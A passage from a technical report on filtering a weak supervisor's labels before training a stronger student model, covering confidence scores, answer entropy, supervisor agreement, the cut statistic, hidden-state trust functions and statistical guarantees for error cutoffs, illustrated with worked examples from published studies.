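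The dispute matters less for filtering than for psychology. Random error in stated confidence harms a filter whether or not it reflects a bias in people's thinking, because it lifts some doubtful labels above the cutoff. This happens more on harder problems, which have more doubtful labels. Errors in measuring accuracy distort the experiment but don't harm the filter.

The difference between random and selected questions also points to a risk for developers who choose problems for their difficulty. If the clues that people normally rely on mislead them on such problems, they will be less accurate but just as confident.

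### Confidence stated by language models

Language models show a similar effect. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B. Across the question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but their answers were right 79% of the time.

The researchers built a test called LifeEval to separate difficulty from subject matter. Given a person's sex and a minimum age, the model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the actual probability from US life tables, so their results are free of the measurement error in accuracy that Juslin and colleagues criticize.

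When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, the average stated confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. This gives a sensitivity of 0.56 by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's measure, which is higher than that of their untrained participants but far from ideal. The comparison is rough because the tasks are very different.

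The models differed widely around this average. Stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability for five models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but only 0.48 for the six others. Claude Haiku 3, one of these six, had an average stated confidence of 80% when the actual probability was 53%, and its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The confidence of Llama 3.1 8B changed almost as little. This is a problem for experiments on weak supervision, where the supervisor is often a small model of this kind.

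LifeEval is also a favorable test because a model can judge a question's difficulty from its wording. For example, a margin of one year is narrower than a margin of 20. The difficulty of a physics problem may be much less obvious to a model that cannot solve it.

Other studies disagree on how well models recognize difficulty:

- Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that the confidence of three models was even less sensitive to difficulty than people's. Asking for the confidence first and the answer separately reduced overconfidence and made the models more sensitive.
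- *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam. They recognized the very hardest tasks as hard, but on the others, their difficulty ratings had little relation to how often they succeeded.
- *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) gives a more favorable picture from Brazilian university entrance exams. Models were right more than 90% of the time when they reported low uncertainty, and their accuracy fell steadily as the reported uncertainty rose.

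The Brazilian result is encouraging for filtering, but it averages over questions of all difficulties. As in the table above, confident answers can be highly accurate overall and still include many errors on the hardest questions.

### The probability a model gives its answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a multiple-choice question, developers can score the model's confidence in an answer by dividing the probability of its letter by the total probability of all the answer letters. If "A" has a probability of 0.60 and the other three letters total 0.20, the score for "A" is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. This score is not available for people, or for some commercial models, whose developers do not release the probabilities.

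This method assumes that a model's probability of writing an answer tracks the probability that the answer is right. The assumption fails when the model reasons in writing first. If its reasoning ends with "therefore the answer is C", the model will almost certainly answer C, however weak the reasoning was.

Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1. The calibration errors were similar, though stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated and token probabilities tended to be higher. The researchers caution that the models reasoned in writing before answering, which distorts the token probabilities.

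One practical advantage of token probabilities is that they produce fewer ties than stated confidence. On LifeEval, 91% of the non-reasoning models' stated confidence values were multiples of 5%, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities. A developer who uses stated confidence to keep the best 20% of labels may therefore find that the cutoff falls in the middle of a large group with the same score.

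### Repeated answers

Developers can also ask the supervisor the same question several times. If the answers vary, the supervisor is probably unsure. One score is the majority share, the share of answers that match the most common one. Another is entropy, which takes all the answers into account:

entropy = − sum over distinct answers of share × ln(share)

Suppose a supervisor answers a math problem five times and gives 12, 12, 12, 15 and 15. The majority share is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.67. If the last answer had been 20, the majority share would still be 0.6, but the entropy would rise to 0.95. Entropy is zero when all the answers are the same.

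Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, used entropy to filter the labels of small supervisor models. To get different answers, they reordered the options in multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o reword math problems. They then trained the student on the half of the problems with the lowest entropy, keeping all of the answers to each problem, including any that disagreed with the majority.

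With Llama 2 7B as the supervisor, label accuracy fell steadily from the low-entropy groups to the high-entropy groups on all four datasets. Entropy therefore ranked labels usefully on average, though Guo and Yang did not separate easy questions from hard ones.

The table below shows the percentage accuracy of a Llama 3 8B student with this supervisor. HellaSwag tests common sense, ETHICS tests moral judgments and GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems. Asking each question several times produces more training data, so the researchers also tested the filter while holding the amount of data constant.

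| Dataset | Supervisor | Student without filter | Student with filter, same amount of data | Student with filter, all retained data | Student trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 80.1 | 78.6 | 84.1 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| MMLU | 40.4 | 44.8 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 60.9 |
| ETHICS | 79.0 | 60.5 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 86.5 |
| GSM8K | 5.8 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 12.6 |

Guo and Yang tested four pairs of supervisor and student on each dataset. With the same amount of data, the filter raised accuracy in 14 of the 16 cases, left it unchanged in one and lowered it slightly in another. Averaged over the four pairs, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points on ETHICS, but by only 1.4 points on HellaSwag, 0.8 on MMLU and 0.6 on GSM8K. On ETHICS, every student trained without the filter did worse than its supervisor, and most of the gain came from making up that shortfall.

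With all the retained data, there was one large loss. A Mistral 7B student fell from 50.9% to 45.8% on MMLU.

The math results show the weakness of keeping a fixed share of the labels. The supervisor solved only 5.8% of the test problems. If it was about as accurate on the training problems, keeping the top half of the labels would have left at most about 11.6% of them correct, even with a perfect ranking.

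Guo and Yang also tried keeping every problem and giving more weight to the answers that the supervisor repeated most often. This usually beat ordinary training too. When Mistral 7B supervised Llama 3 8B, the student scored 12.4% on the math problems with weighting and 10.5% with the filter. The supervisor itself scored 11.6%. But on ETHICS, the filter did better than weighting in three of the four pairs.

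The test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so these experiments don't show how the students would do on harder problems.

Neither entropy nor the rule that Cheng and colleagues propose can reveal a mistake that the supervisor makes every time. Rewording the question helps only if the mistake depends on the wording. Guo and Yang suggest that their method could be used with human annotators, but people may remember their first answer and repeat it.

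### Agreement between supervisors

Asking several supervisors can expose a mistake that one of them always makes, as long as the others do not share it. The score is again the majority share or the entropy, calculated over supervisors instead of repetitions.

Agreement is good evidence that a label is correct only if the supervisors are usually right. Suppose three supervisors answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has an 80% chance of being right. All three give the correct answer with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and the wrong one with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so when they agree, they are right 98% of the time. On a hard question where each has only a 30% chance of being right, these probabilities are 0.027 and 0.343, so a unanimous answer is right only 7% of the time, compared with 30% for a single supervisor's answer.

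In *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022) studied supervisors that are simple rules written by experts. For example, one rule might label a review positive if it contains "good", and another might label it negative if it contains "bad". A rule gives no label if its word is absent. When rules conflict, the label comes from a majority vote or a more elaborate statistical model.

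Lang and colleagues ranked the labels on a set of Yelp reviews, using eight such rules, by the entropy of the combined vote. They describe this score as badly miscalibrated for the majority vote, probably because most rules don't apply to any given review. If only one rule applies, the vote is unanimous and the entropy is zero, the same as if all eight had agreed. In this report's terms, this is a failure of ranking, since selecting the labels with the lowest entropy depends only on their order.

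### Agreement with the labels of similar problems

Lang and colleagues got better results with the cut statistic, an older method for finding mislabeled examples. It assumes that similar problems usually have the same true answer, so a label that differs from those of its neighbors is suspect. The procedure has five steps:

1. Use a pretrained model such as BERT to turn each problem into a list of numbers, so that similar problems are close together.
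2. Link each problem to its 20 nearest neighbors, and give each link a weight of 1 / (1 + distance), so that closer neighbors count more.
3. For each problem, add up the weights of the links to neighbors with a different label. Such links are called cut, and their total is J.
4. Compare J with the total that would be expected if labels were assigned at random in their overall proportions.
5. Keep the problems whose totals are furthest below this expectation.

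If a share P of all the labels are the same as the problem's own label, the comparison in step 4 is

Z = (J − (1 − P) × sum of weights) / √(P × (1 − P) × sum of squared weights).

Suppose a problem labeled "yes" has 20 links, each with a weight of 0.5, and two of its neighbors are labeled "no". Then J is 1. If half of all labels are "yes", the expected value of J is 5 and Z is −3.6, so the label looks reliable. If 90% of all labels are "yes", the expected value of J is 1 and Z is 0, because chance alone would produce 18 matching neighbors on average.

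On the Yelp reviews, the cut statistic selected more accurate labels than entropy did for all five ways of combining the rules. The researchers then trained two kinds of student on seven text datasets using the same five methods, for a total of 70 combinations. Selection improved the student's accuracy in 61 of them, and the average gain over all 70 was 3.65 percentage points. The largest gain was 19 points, from 72% to 91%, on a task of identifying relations between words in a sentence.

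These gains depend on some true labels, which the researchers used to decide what share of the data to keep. A random sample of 100 true labels worked about as well for this choice as the full validation sets, which averaged more than 2,500 labels. Without any true labels, the best fixed choice was to keep 60% of the data, which gave a median gain of 1.7 points.

The method also depends on which examples the pretrained model treats as similar. On movie reviews, a student trained on all the majority-vote labels reached 78.3%. Selecting labels with ordinary BERT raised this to 81.9%, and selecting them with a BERT already trained to judge sentiment on other reviews raised it to 87.2%. No such model may exist for the problems a supervisor finds hardest.

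The cut statistic also misses mistakes that the supervisor repeats across similar problems, and it can even rank wrong labels as more reliable than correct ones. In the running example, 70% of the labels on hard problems are wrong. If these are yes-or-no problems and a hard problem's neighbors are also hard and have the same true answer, most of the neighbors will have the wrong label, so a correct label will look like a mistake because it disagrees with them.

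Lang and colleagues considered giving suspect problems the majority label of their neighbors, but this mostly failed to improve the training data. They point out that relabeling makes the data worse if labels are mostly wrong on hard examples, and that discarding suspect labels is more cautious.

### Coverage against purity

A stricter cutoff should give cleaner labels but leaves fewer of them. Lang and colleagues derive a bound that makes this trade-off explicit for yes-or-no questions. Let α be the share of "yes" labels that are wrong and γ the share of "no" labels that are wrong, with α + γ below 1. If the balance between the two labels stays the same, the student's error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at most an amount roughly proportional to

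1 / (1 − α − γ) × √(model complexity / number of retained labels).

Both errors are averages of the error rates on true "yes" and true "no" questions. Halving the number of labels multiplies the square root by about 1.41, so 1 − α − γ must grow by the same factor to compensate. For example, if 20% of each kind of label are wrong, 1 − α − γ is 0.6 and would have to rise above 0.85. The filter would therefore have to reduce the share of wrong labels to less than about 7.5%.

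The bound makes the strong assumption that, given the true answer, the information that determines the label is independent of the information the student sees. Lang and colleagues have in mind cases such as radiology, where the labels come from doctors' notes and the student sees only the X-rays. The supervisor's errors are then random noise to the student, so the only benefit of filtering is that the student needs less data.

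A supervisor who fails on hard problems violates this assumption if the student can tell which problems are hard. Selection also changes the mix of problems in that case, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that it may keep only the easy ones. They note, however, that keyword rules already leave out every text without a keyword.

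## Using checked labels to predict correctness and set the cutoff

A better source than the supervisors has marked each checked label as correct or incorrect, so checked labels can reveal mistakes that the supervisors make every time. Confidence, consistency and agreement come from the supervisors themselves and cannot reveal these mistakes. Developers can train a predictor of correctness on the checked labels and use it to score all the unchecked ones. They can also use the checked labels to measure how many labels above a cutoff are wrong.

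### Predicting correctness from hidden states

Uzunoğlu and colleagues call their reliability score a trust function. It is a small neural network whose input is a hidden state of the supervisor, which is the list of numbers that a language model computes for each token at each of its layers. Earlier research suggested that hidden states carry information about whether an answer is correct, even when the model gives a wrong answer. The procedure has five steps:

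1. The supervisor answers the problems in a source dataset, for which the true answers are known.
2. Developers mark each of its answers as right or wrong.
3. They train the network to predict this mark from the hidden state in the last layer at the last token of the answer. At that point, the supervisor has processed the whole question and any reasoning it wrote.
4. The supervisor labels a target dataset without known answers, and the network gives each label a score between 0 and 1.
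5. Developers keep the labels with the highest scores and train the student on them.

The choice of hidden state makes a large difference. On chess puzzles, the hidden state at the last token of the answer gave an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.74 for the last token of the question and 0.77 for an average over all the answer tokens.

More checked labels also improve the score. On chess puzzles, its AUC was 0.76 with 100 labels, 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. A few hundred may therefore be enough for a useful score but not an excellent one.

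This method requires access to the supervisor's activations, so it doesn't work for human supervisors. Predicting whether a human's labels are correct would require some other input, such as the text of the problem and the answer.

### How well the score transfers

The table shows how the trust function did on four kinds of problems.

| Target problems | Source of checked labels | Supervisor | AUC | Purity |
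|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge, average of five datasets | MMLU | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Competition math (MATH) | Grade-school math (GSM8K) | Gemma 3 1B | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Olympiad math (Omni-MATH) | MATH | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Chess puzzles (Lichess) | Other Lichess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The two math rows have almost the same AUC but very different purity. Gemma solved about 44% of the MATH test problems, so it probably produced more than 3,000 correct labels on the 7,500 training problems, and the filter needed to select only 500 of them. On Omni-MATH, the researchers kept 416 of 2,749 labels, basing that number on how many problems the supervisor had solved. This left few correct labels to spare, and about 30% of the retained labels were wrong.

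Wrong labels were more common at some difficulty levels than at others. Omni-MATH rates each problem's difficulty, and the table below breaks down the 416 retained labels by that rating. A label counts as correct if either the answer-matching software or a judge model accepted it.

| Difficulty rating | Problems | Retained labels | Share retained | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 | 71% | 80% |
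| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 | 31% | 67% |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 | 9% | 65% |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 | 4% | 19% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 | 2% | 21% |

The trust function filtered hard problems heavily, keeping only 51 labels from the two hardest groups, which make up two thirds of the dataset. But about four fifths of those 51 labels were wrong.

The world-knowledge results look much better, but they may be inflated. The AUC rounded to 1.00 on two collections of science questions, OpenBookQA and both versions of ARC. It was 0.85 on SciQ, another set of science questions, and 0.76 on SocialIQA, which tests social common sense. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that a trust function trained on MMLU did better on these five datasets than trust functions trained on the datasets themselves, with an average AUC of 0.92 compared with 0.82. They credit the size of MMLU's training set, about 100,000 questions. However,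 the makers of MMLU took many of those questions from other datasets, including ARC and OpenBookQA, so the trust function may have trained on some of the questions it later scored. SciQ and SocialIQA are probably fairer tests, and purity was still high on them, at 0.98 and 0.91 respectively.

All of these transfers were between tasks with the same answer format, for example from one set of multiple-choice questions to another. When the researchers trained a trust function on chess puzzles and applied it to multiple-choice questions, the AUC fell to 0.56, barely better than chance. Developers therefore need checked labels in the same format as the labels they want to filter.

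### Students trained on the retained labels

Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared the trust function with three other ways of choosing training data: a random sample of the supervisor's labels, the labels the supervisor gave the highest probability, and true labels. In each test, all methods used the same number of labels. The table shows the student model's percentage accuracy. AIME is a difficult high-school mathematics competition, and the student models tested on it were trained on Omni-MATH problems.

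| Test | Supervisor | Student | Before training | Random labels | Most confident labels | Trust function | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| World knowledge | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| AIME | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 20.7 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| AIME | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
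| MATH | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 41.3 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 14B | 0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 13B | 0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

The filtered labels had the clearest benefit on MATH, where they helped the Llama student almost as much as true labels did, while random and confident labels made it worse than before training. On AIME, random labels already produced most of the improvement. Qwen models are known to improve at math even when the rewards in training are unrelated to the right answers, so the researchers added the test with Llama.

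In 21 comparisons, students trained on the filtered labels did significantly better than those trained on true labels in 5 and significantly worse in 7, with no significant difference in the other 9. The worst results were in chess, where the two larger OLMo students scored 12 to 13 points lower with the filtered labels.

The researchers describe their results as "near-lossless", but this depends on a favorable comparison. The students in the last column had no more true labels than the filter kept. For the world-knowledge tests, the filter kept as many labels as the supervisor had gotten right, up to 2,000. Developers would not know how many labels were right without true answers for the target dataset, so these experiments show how well the score ranks labels but not how to choose a cutoff.

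The column for random labels also differs from training without a filter, since a developer who doesn't filter could use every label.

An outside model can sometimes score labels as well as a trust function. On AIME, the Qwen3 4B student reached 23.3% accuracy with labels selected by a 72-billion-parameter model trained to grade math solutions, compared with 22.0% with labels selected by the trust function. For an 8B student with a 4B supervisor, selecting labels with the grader gave 27.5%, and selecting them with the trust function gave 27.9%. However, a grader of that size is a stronger supervisor than the one whose labels it grades.

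### Why filtering helped

Filtering may help the student by removing concept shift, so that fewer of its labels are wrong, but it also changes which problems the student sees. Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran two controls in chess to separate these effects.

In the first, they chose random puzzles with the same spread of difficulty as the retained ones and kept the supervisor's moves, which had roughly the usual share of errors. In the second, they used the retained puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the true ones from the dataset. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four Qwen3 students.

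| Training data | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, supervisor's moves | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Puzzles matched for difficulty, supervisor's moves | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Random puzzles, true moves | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| Retained puzzles, supervisor's moves | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Retained puzzles, true moves | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |

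Matching the difficulty of the filtered puzzles gave the smallest student most of the filter's benefit and the 4B student about a third of it. It made the two larger students slightly worse, so easier puzzles do not explain their gains from the filter.

Replacing the retained moves with the true ones changed fewer than 5% of the labels and slightly lowered every student's accuracy. The researchers used Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, to analyze the moves that the dataset counts as wrong, and about two thirds led to a winning checkmate. The labels may therefore be cleaner than the measured purity of 95% suggests.

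Uzunoğlu and colleagues conclude from these controls that the main benefit comes from the choice of puzzles. This holds for the 14B student. True moves on random puzzles raised its accuracy by 1.8 points over the supervisor's moves, and switching to the retained puzzles added another 3.7. But the 4B and 8B students did slightly better when trained with true moves on random puzzles than on the retained ones. Cleaner labels can explain all of the 4B student's gain and about three quarters of the 8B student's.

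It is unclear why the retained puzzles are better for the largest student. The researchers found that these puzzles push the student's internal representations in more similar directions during training, which may make learning more efficient, but they didn't test this with a control.

The supervisor solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, but its training labels were probably better than that score suggests. If it was equally bad on the training puzzles, replacing nearly all of its moves with correct ones should have helped the 14B student by much more than 1.8 points.

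### A chain of students

A student that surpasses its supervisor can label data for the next student. Uzunoğlu and colleagues built such a chain in chess, starting with Qwen3 0.6B as the supervisor and training students of 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters. At each step, they filtered the labels with a trust function.

The final student in the chain solved 48.2% of the test puzzles. A 14B student trained directly on filtered labels from the 0.6B model solved 44.1%, and one trained on filtered labels from the 8B model solved 46.1%. Without filtering, the chain reached only 39.1%, so most of its advantage depended on the filter.

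Each new supervisor has different hidden states, so it needs its own trust function. The researchers chose chess for this experiment because Lichess has enough solved puzzles to train one at every step. The chain therefore doesn't show that developers can start with a few checked labels and keep improving indefinitely.

### Setting a cutoff

Suppose developers check a random sample of labels and find that 3% of those above some cutoff are wrong. The true error rate above the cutoff could be higher, because the sample may have been lucky. They therefore add a safety margin. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use one based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value:

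upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Here n is the number of checked labels above the cutoff, and developers accept a risk δ that the true error rate exceeds the bound. They choose the lowest cutoff whose upper bound is at or below the target.

In a test on chess puzzles with 3,000 checked labels, a target error rate of 10% and a δ of 0.1, the rule gave a cutoff of 0.895 and retained 16.1% of the unchecked labels. About 474 of the checked labels were above the cutoff, so the margin was √(2.30 / 948), or 4.9 percentage points. To meet the target with this margin, at most 24 of the 474 could be wrong. The actual error rate among the retained labels was below 10%.

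### How many checked labels a guarantee needs

Developers need to check the fewest labels when a random sample of n labels above the cutoff contains no errors. With Hoeffding's inequality and 95% confidence, the margin alone must then be no higher than the error limit, so n must be at least ln(20) / (2 × limit²).

When none of the checked labels are wrong, the binomial distribution gives an exact bound on the error rate with far fewer labels. If 5% of the retained labels were wrong, the probability that 59 labels drawn at random would all be correct is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Finding no errors among 59 labels therefore rules out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

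| Error limit | Checked labels needed (Hoeffding) | Checked labels needed (exact binomial) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 59 |
| 1% | 14,979 | 299 |

Hoeffding's inequality requires more labels than the exact method because its margin is the same for every error rate, even though the observed rate varies much less when errors are rare. Reducing the limit from 5% to 1% multiplies the number of labels needed by 25 with Hoeffding but only by about 5 with the exact method.

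These numbers count only labels above the cutoff. If developers sample from the whole pool and the filter keeps 16.1% of it, they have to check about 370 labels to get 59 above the cutoff. They can avoid checking the extra labels by choosing the cutoff first and sampling only from the labels that pass.

A retained set is likely to pass with the minimum number of checks only if its error rate is far below the limit. In the running example, 1.7% of the 600 labels on easy problems are wrong. A random sample of 59 would contain no errors only about 35% of the time, so a developer testing for a 5% limit would usually fail. To allow for one error, the developer would need to check 93 labels instead of 59.

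### Trying many cutoffs

A 95% guarantee holds for a cutoff that developers choose before they see the results. If they try 20 cutoffs that are all slightly too low, each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one cutoff passes would be up to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Neighboring cutoffs share most of their checked labels, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. Checking more labels until a cutoff passes creates the same problem.

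The standard correction divides δ by the number of cutoffs. In the chess run, Uzunoğlu and colleagues considered 3,000 cutoffs, one for each checked label. At the cutoff they chose, the correction raises the margin from 4.9 to 10.4 percentage points. That margin alone exceeds the 10% target, so the test would fail even with no observed errors. The lowest corrected bound at any cutoff was 15.1%, so no cutoff met the target.

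The published result therefore uses the uncorrected margin, and its formal guarantee would hold only if the cutoff were fixed in advance. The researchers acknowledge this and point out that the actual error rate stayed below the target in every configuration they ran.

Developers could remedy this in two ways. They could consider only 100 cutoffs, but the margin for 474 labels would still be 8.5 points. Or they could choose the cutoff with half of the checked labels and test it with the other half. They would then need no correction, but only about 237 labels would be left above the cutoff, and the margin would be 7 points.

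*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) avoids the correction by limiting the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset. An AI model labels the cases on which it is most certain, and developers pay experts to label the rest, counting the expert labels as correct. Lowering the cutoff never reduces this share, so the share first exceeds the limit at a single point. Developers start with the most certain labels, then lower the cutoff until the upper bound on the share exceeds the limit. They can go too far only if the bound is wrong at the point where the true share first exceeds the limit, so it doesn't matter how many other cutoffs they try.

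The error rate among the retained labels alone can go up or down as the cutoff falls, because the newly added labels may be cleaner than those already retained. But developers can still avoid the correction if they fix a list of cutoffs in advance, test them from strictest to loosest and stop at the first failure. They can end up with a bad cutoff only if the first bad one on the list passes by luck, which has a probability of at most δ. The strictest cutoff on the list must have enough checked labels above it, or the procedure will stop immediately.

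### Whole-dataset error and retained error

Candès and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4o on three text-labeling tasks. With a limit of 5% wrong labels in the whole dataset, GPT-4o could replace experts on 14% of cases when judging the political bias of news articles, 28% when judging whether headlines treat global warming as serious, and 18% when judging whether texts contain misinformation. On ImageNet photographs, an image classifier could replace experts on 60% of cases.

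They compared this with accepting every label where GPT-4o's stated uncertainty was below 10%. This fixed rule kept total error within the 5% limit for political bias (3.0%) but not for misinformation (7.1%) or global warming (10.1%). Lowering the uncertainty threshold to 5% kept error within the limit on all three tasks, but replaced experts on fewer than 3% of the misinformation cases. Without checked labels, a developer could not have known which threshold suited each task.

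A dataset can meet the limit even if its machine labels are unreliable. With the 10% threshold, GPT-4o labeled 17.8% of the political articles, and its mistakes made up 3.0% of the whole dataset, so about one in six of its labels was wrong. The full dataset has a lower error rate because experts labeled the rest. Filtering by reliability has no experts to do this, so a student would train only on the machine labels, with their higher error rate.

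### Limiting the expected error among retained labels

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, limit the error rate among the accepted labels directly. Their method, Conformal Labeling, compares each unchecked label with the mistakes in a checked sample:

1. Check n randomly chosen labels, and let w be the number that are wrong.
2. For each of the m unchecked labels, calculate roughly what share of those w mistakes looked even more reliable than this label. Call this share p.
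3. Sort the unchecked labels by p, from lowest to highest.
4. Accept the first j labels, where j is the largest number for which the jth value of p is at most limit × j × (n + 1) / (m × (w + 1)).

A low p means that few known mistakes looked as reliable as this label. The formula in the last step comes from estimating the error rate among the accepted labels, which must not exceed the limit. Of the m unchecked labels, about m × w / n are wrong, and about a share p of these will be accepted. Dividing p × m × w / n by j, the number of accepted labels, gives the estimated error rate. The formula also adds 1 in two places, a small correction that makes the guarantee hold for samples of any size.

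For example, suppose developers check 200 labels, find 28 wrong and have 1,000 unchecked labels. A cutoff lets through 600 of the unchecked labels, and one of the 28 wrong labels looks more reliable than the least reliable of those 600. To break ties, the method sets p at random between 1/29 and 2/29. If p is 2/29, the estimated number of wrong labels among the 600 is 1,000 × (29/201) × (2/29), or about 10 (1.7%).

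In the experiments, the method kept the average error rate close to the limit without exceeding it. On MMLU, 36% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B were wrong. With a limit of 10%, the method accepted 41% of the answers, of which 9.9% were wrong on average.

The share of labels the method accepts depends on how well the score ranks them. On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, one model got 8.9% of the problems wrong and another got 6.0% wrong. With an error limit of 5%, the method accepted 75% of the first model's labels but only 51% of the second's, even though the second model was more accurate.

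The guarantee covers the average over many repetitions, so the error rate in any particular retained set can exceed the limit. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 checked labels in most experiments. In one test, results varied widely with 100 checked labels and much less with 500. Increasing the number to 1,000 helped only a little.

The researchers also offer a version that limits the error rate within each group of problems separately. This could prevent correct labels on easy problems from offsetting confident mistakes on hard ones in the overall error rate, but it requires checked labels from every group.

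### Labeling in rounds

Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, study a procedure similar to those of commercial labeling services such as Amazon's SageMaker Ground Truth. People label a small batch of data, and a model trains on it. The system then uses a separate set of checked labels to find a confidence threshold above which the model's error rate, plus a margin, is below the limit. It accepts the model's labels above that threshold and removes everything above it from both the pool and the checked set. People then label another batch from the remaining pool, and the process repeats.

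The promise in the title is that a poor model can still label many cases accurately. In one artificial example, the two classes form concentric circles, so any model that separates them with a straight line is wrong half the time. But such a model can be accurate in part of the space, and the next round can train a new model for the rest. This procedure labeled almost all the data with an error rate below 1%, while a single model that labeled only the cases it was confident about covered roughly 25%.

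The pitfall is that this method can need many checked labels. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that the excess error stays proportional to ε if the number of checked labels in each round grows with 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples the number that is sufficient. The system also removes checked labels along with the cases it has labeled, which leaves fewer for later rounds, when the remaining cases are those that were difficult for the earlier models.

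A better score can reduce the number of cases that people have to label. In *Pearls from Pebbles*, Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small image classifier that was right only 55% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They set an error limit of 5%. With the classifier's own probabilities as the score, the system accepted labels for 2.9% of the images, and 10% of those labels were wrong. Recalibrating the probabilities by temperature scaling, a standard method, raised the share accepted to 4.9% but also raised the error rate to 14%.

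They then trained a small network on outputs from the classifier's last two layers to accept as many labels as possible while keeping errors low. The network accepted 50% of the images with an error rate of 3.4%. Like the trust function, its score comes from checked labels and the model's internal activations. The network was trained specifically to separate right from wrong answers near the cutoff, which calibration alone does not do.

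Of the 1,000 checked labels, 500 were used to train the score and the other 500 to set the cutoff. The split matters because a network can partly memorize which of its training labels are wrong and give them low scores. The error rate above the cutoff would then be lower on the training labels than on new ones.

### Checking easier problems than those being filtered

All of these guarantees assume that the checked labels come from the same mix of problems as the labels developers want to filter. Huang and colleagues state that theirs doesn't hold otherwise, although in experiments their method still worked when the mixes differed moderately.

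In the running example, labels with a score of 0.95 were correct 99% of the time on easy problems but only 50% of the time on hard ones. A developer who checks only easy problems will find an error rate of about 1% and may conclude that a cutoff of 0.95 is safe. But if the pool has the same mix of easy and hard problems as the problems in use, about 20% of the retained labels will be wrong. Checking more easy problems would make the 1% estimate more precise, but it would still leave out the errors on hard problems.

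Reweighting the checked labels can correct for a different mix of problems if the score and the supervisor's accuracy still behave the same way within each kind of problem. It also requires some checked labels of every kind. If hard problems are rare in the checked sample, each one gets a large weight, and the margin has to be much wider.

Training a predictor on easy problems carries a similar risk. Uzunoğlu and colleagues decided how many Omni-MATH labels to keep partly from the trust function's purity on its training data, which came from the easier MATH dataset. On Omni-MATH, purity fell to 69%, and to about 20% on the hardest problems, but detecting the drop required the true answers.

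To guarantee an error rate below 5% on those hardest problems, a developer would need at least 59 checked labels by the exact method, but the filter retained only 51. Even with a larger pool, the developer would need a checker who can solve olympiad problems that the supervisor cannot. The checker's answers could themselves serve as training labels, so developers who can get many such checks have less need for the filter. When the supervisors are the best available human experts, there may be nobody who can check their labels on the hardest problems, in which case the error rate above the cutoff on those problems remains unknown.

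## Wrong labels that pass the filter

Almost every filter keeps some wrong labels, and the overall error rate does not show which problems they are on. Suppose a confidence filter in the running example keeps 90% of the correct labels and 50% of the wrong ones on easy problems. On medium problems it keeps 60% and 40%, and on hard problems 30% and 40%.

| Difficulty | Labels retained | Of these, correct | Of these, wrong | Error before filtering | Error after filtering |
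|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 536 | 531 | 5 | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Medium | 168 | 144 | 24 | 20% | 14% |
| Hard | 37 | 9 | 28 | 70% | 76% |
| All | 741 | 684 | 57 | 14% | 7.7% |

The overall error rate falls from 14% to 7.7%, but the error rate on hard problems rises from 70% to 76%. At each level of difficulty,

wrong ÷ correct after filtering = (wrong ÷ correct before filtering) × (share of wrong labels retained ÷ share of correct labels retained).

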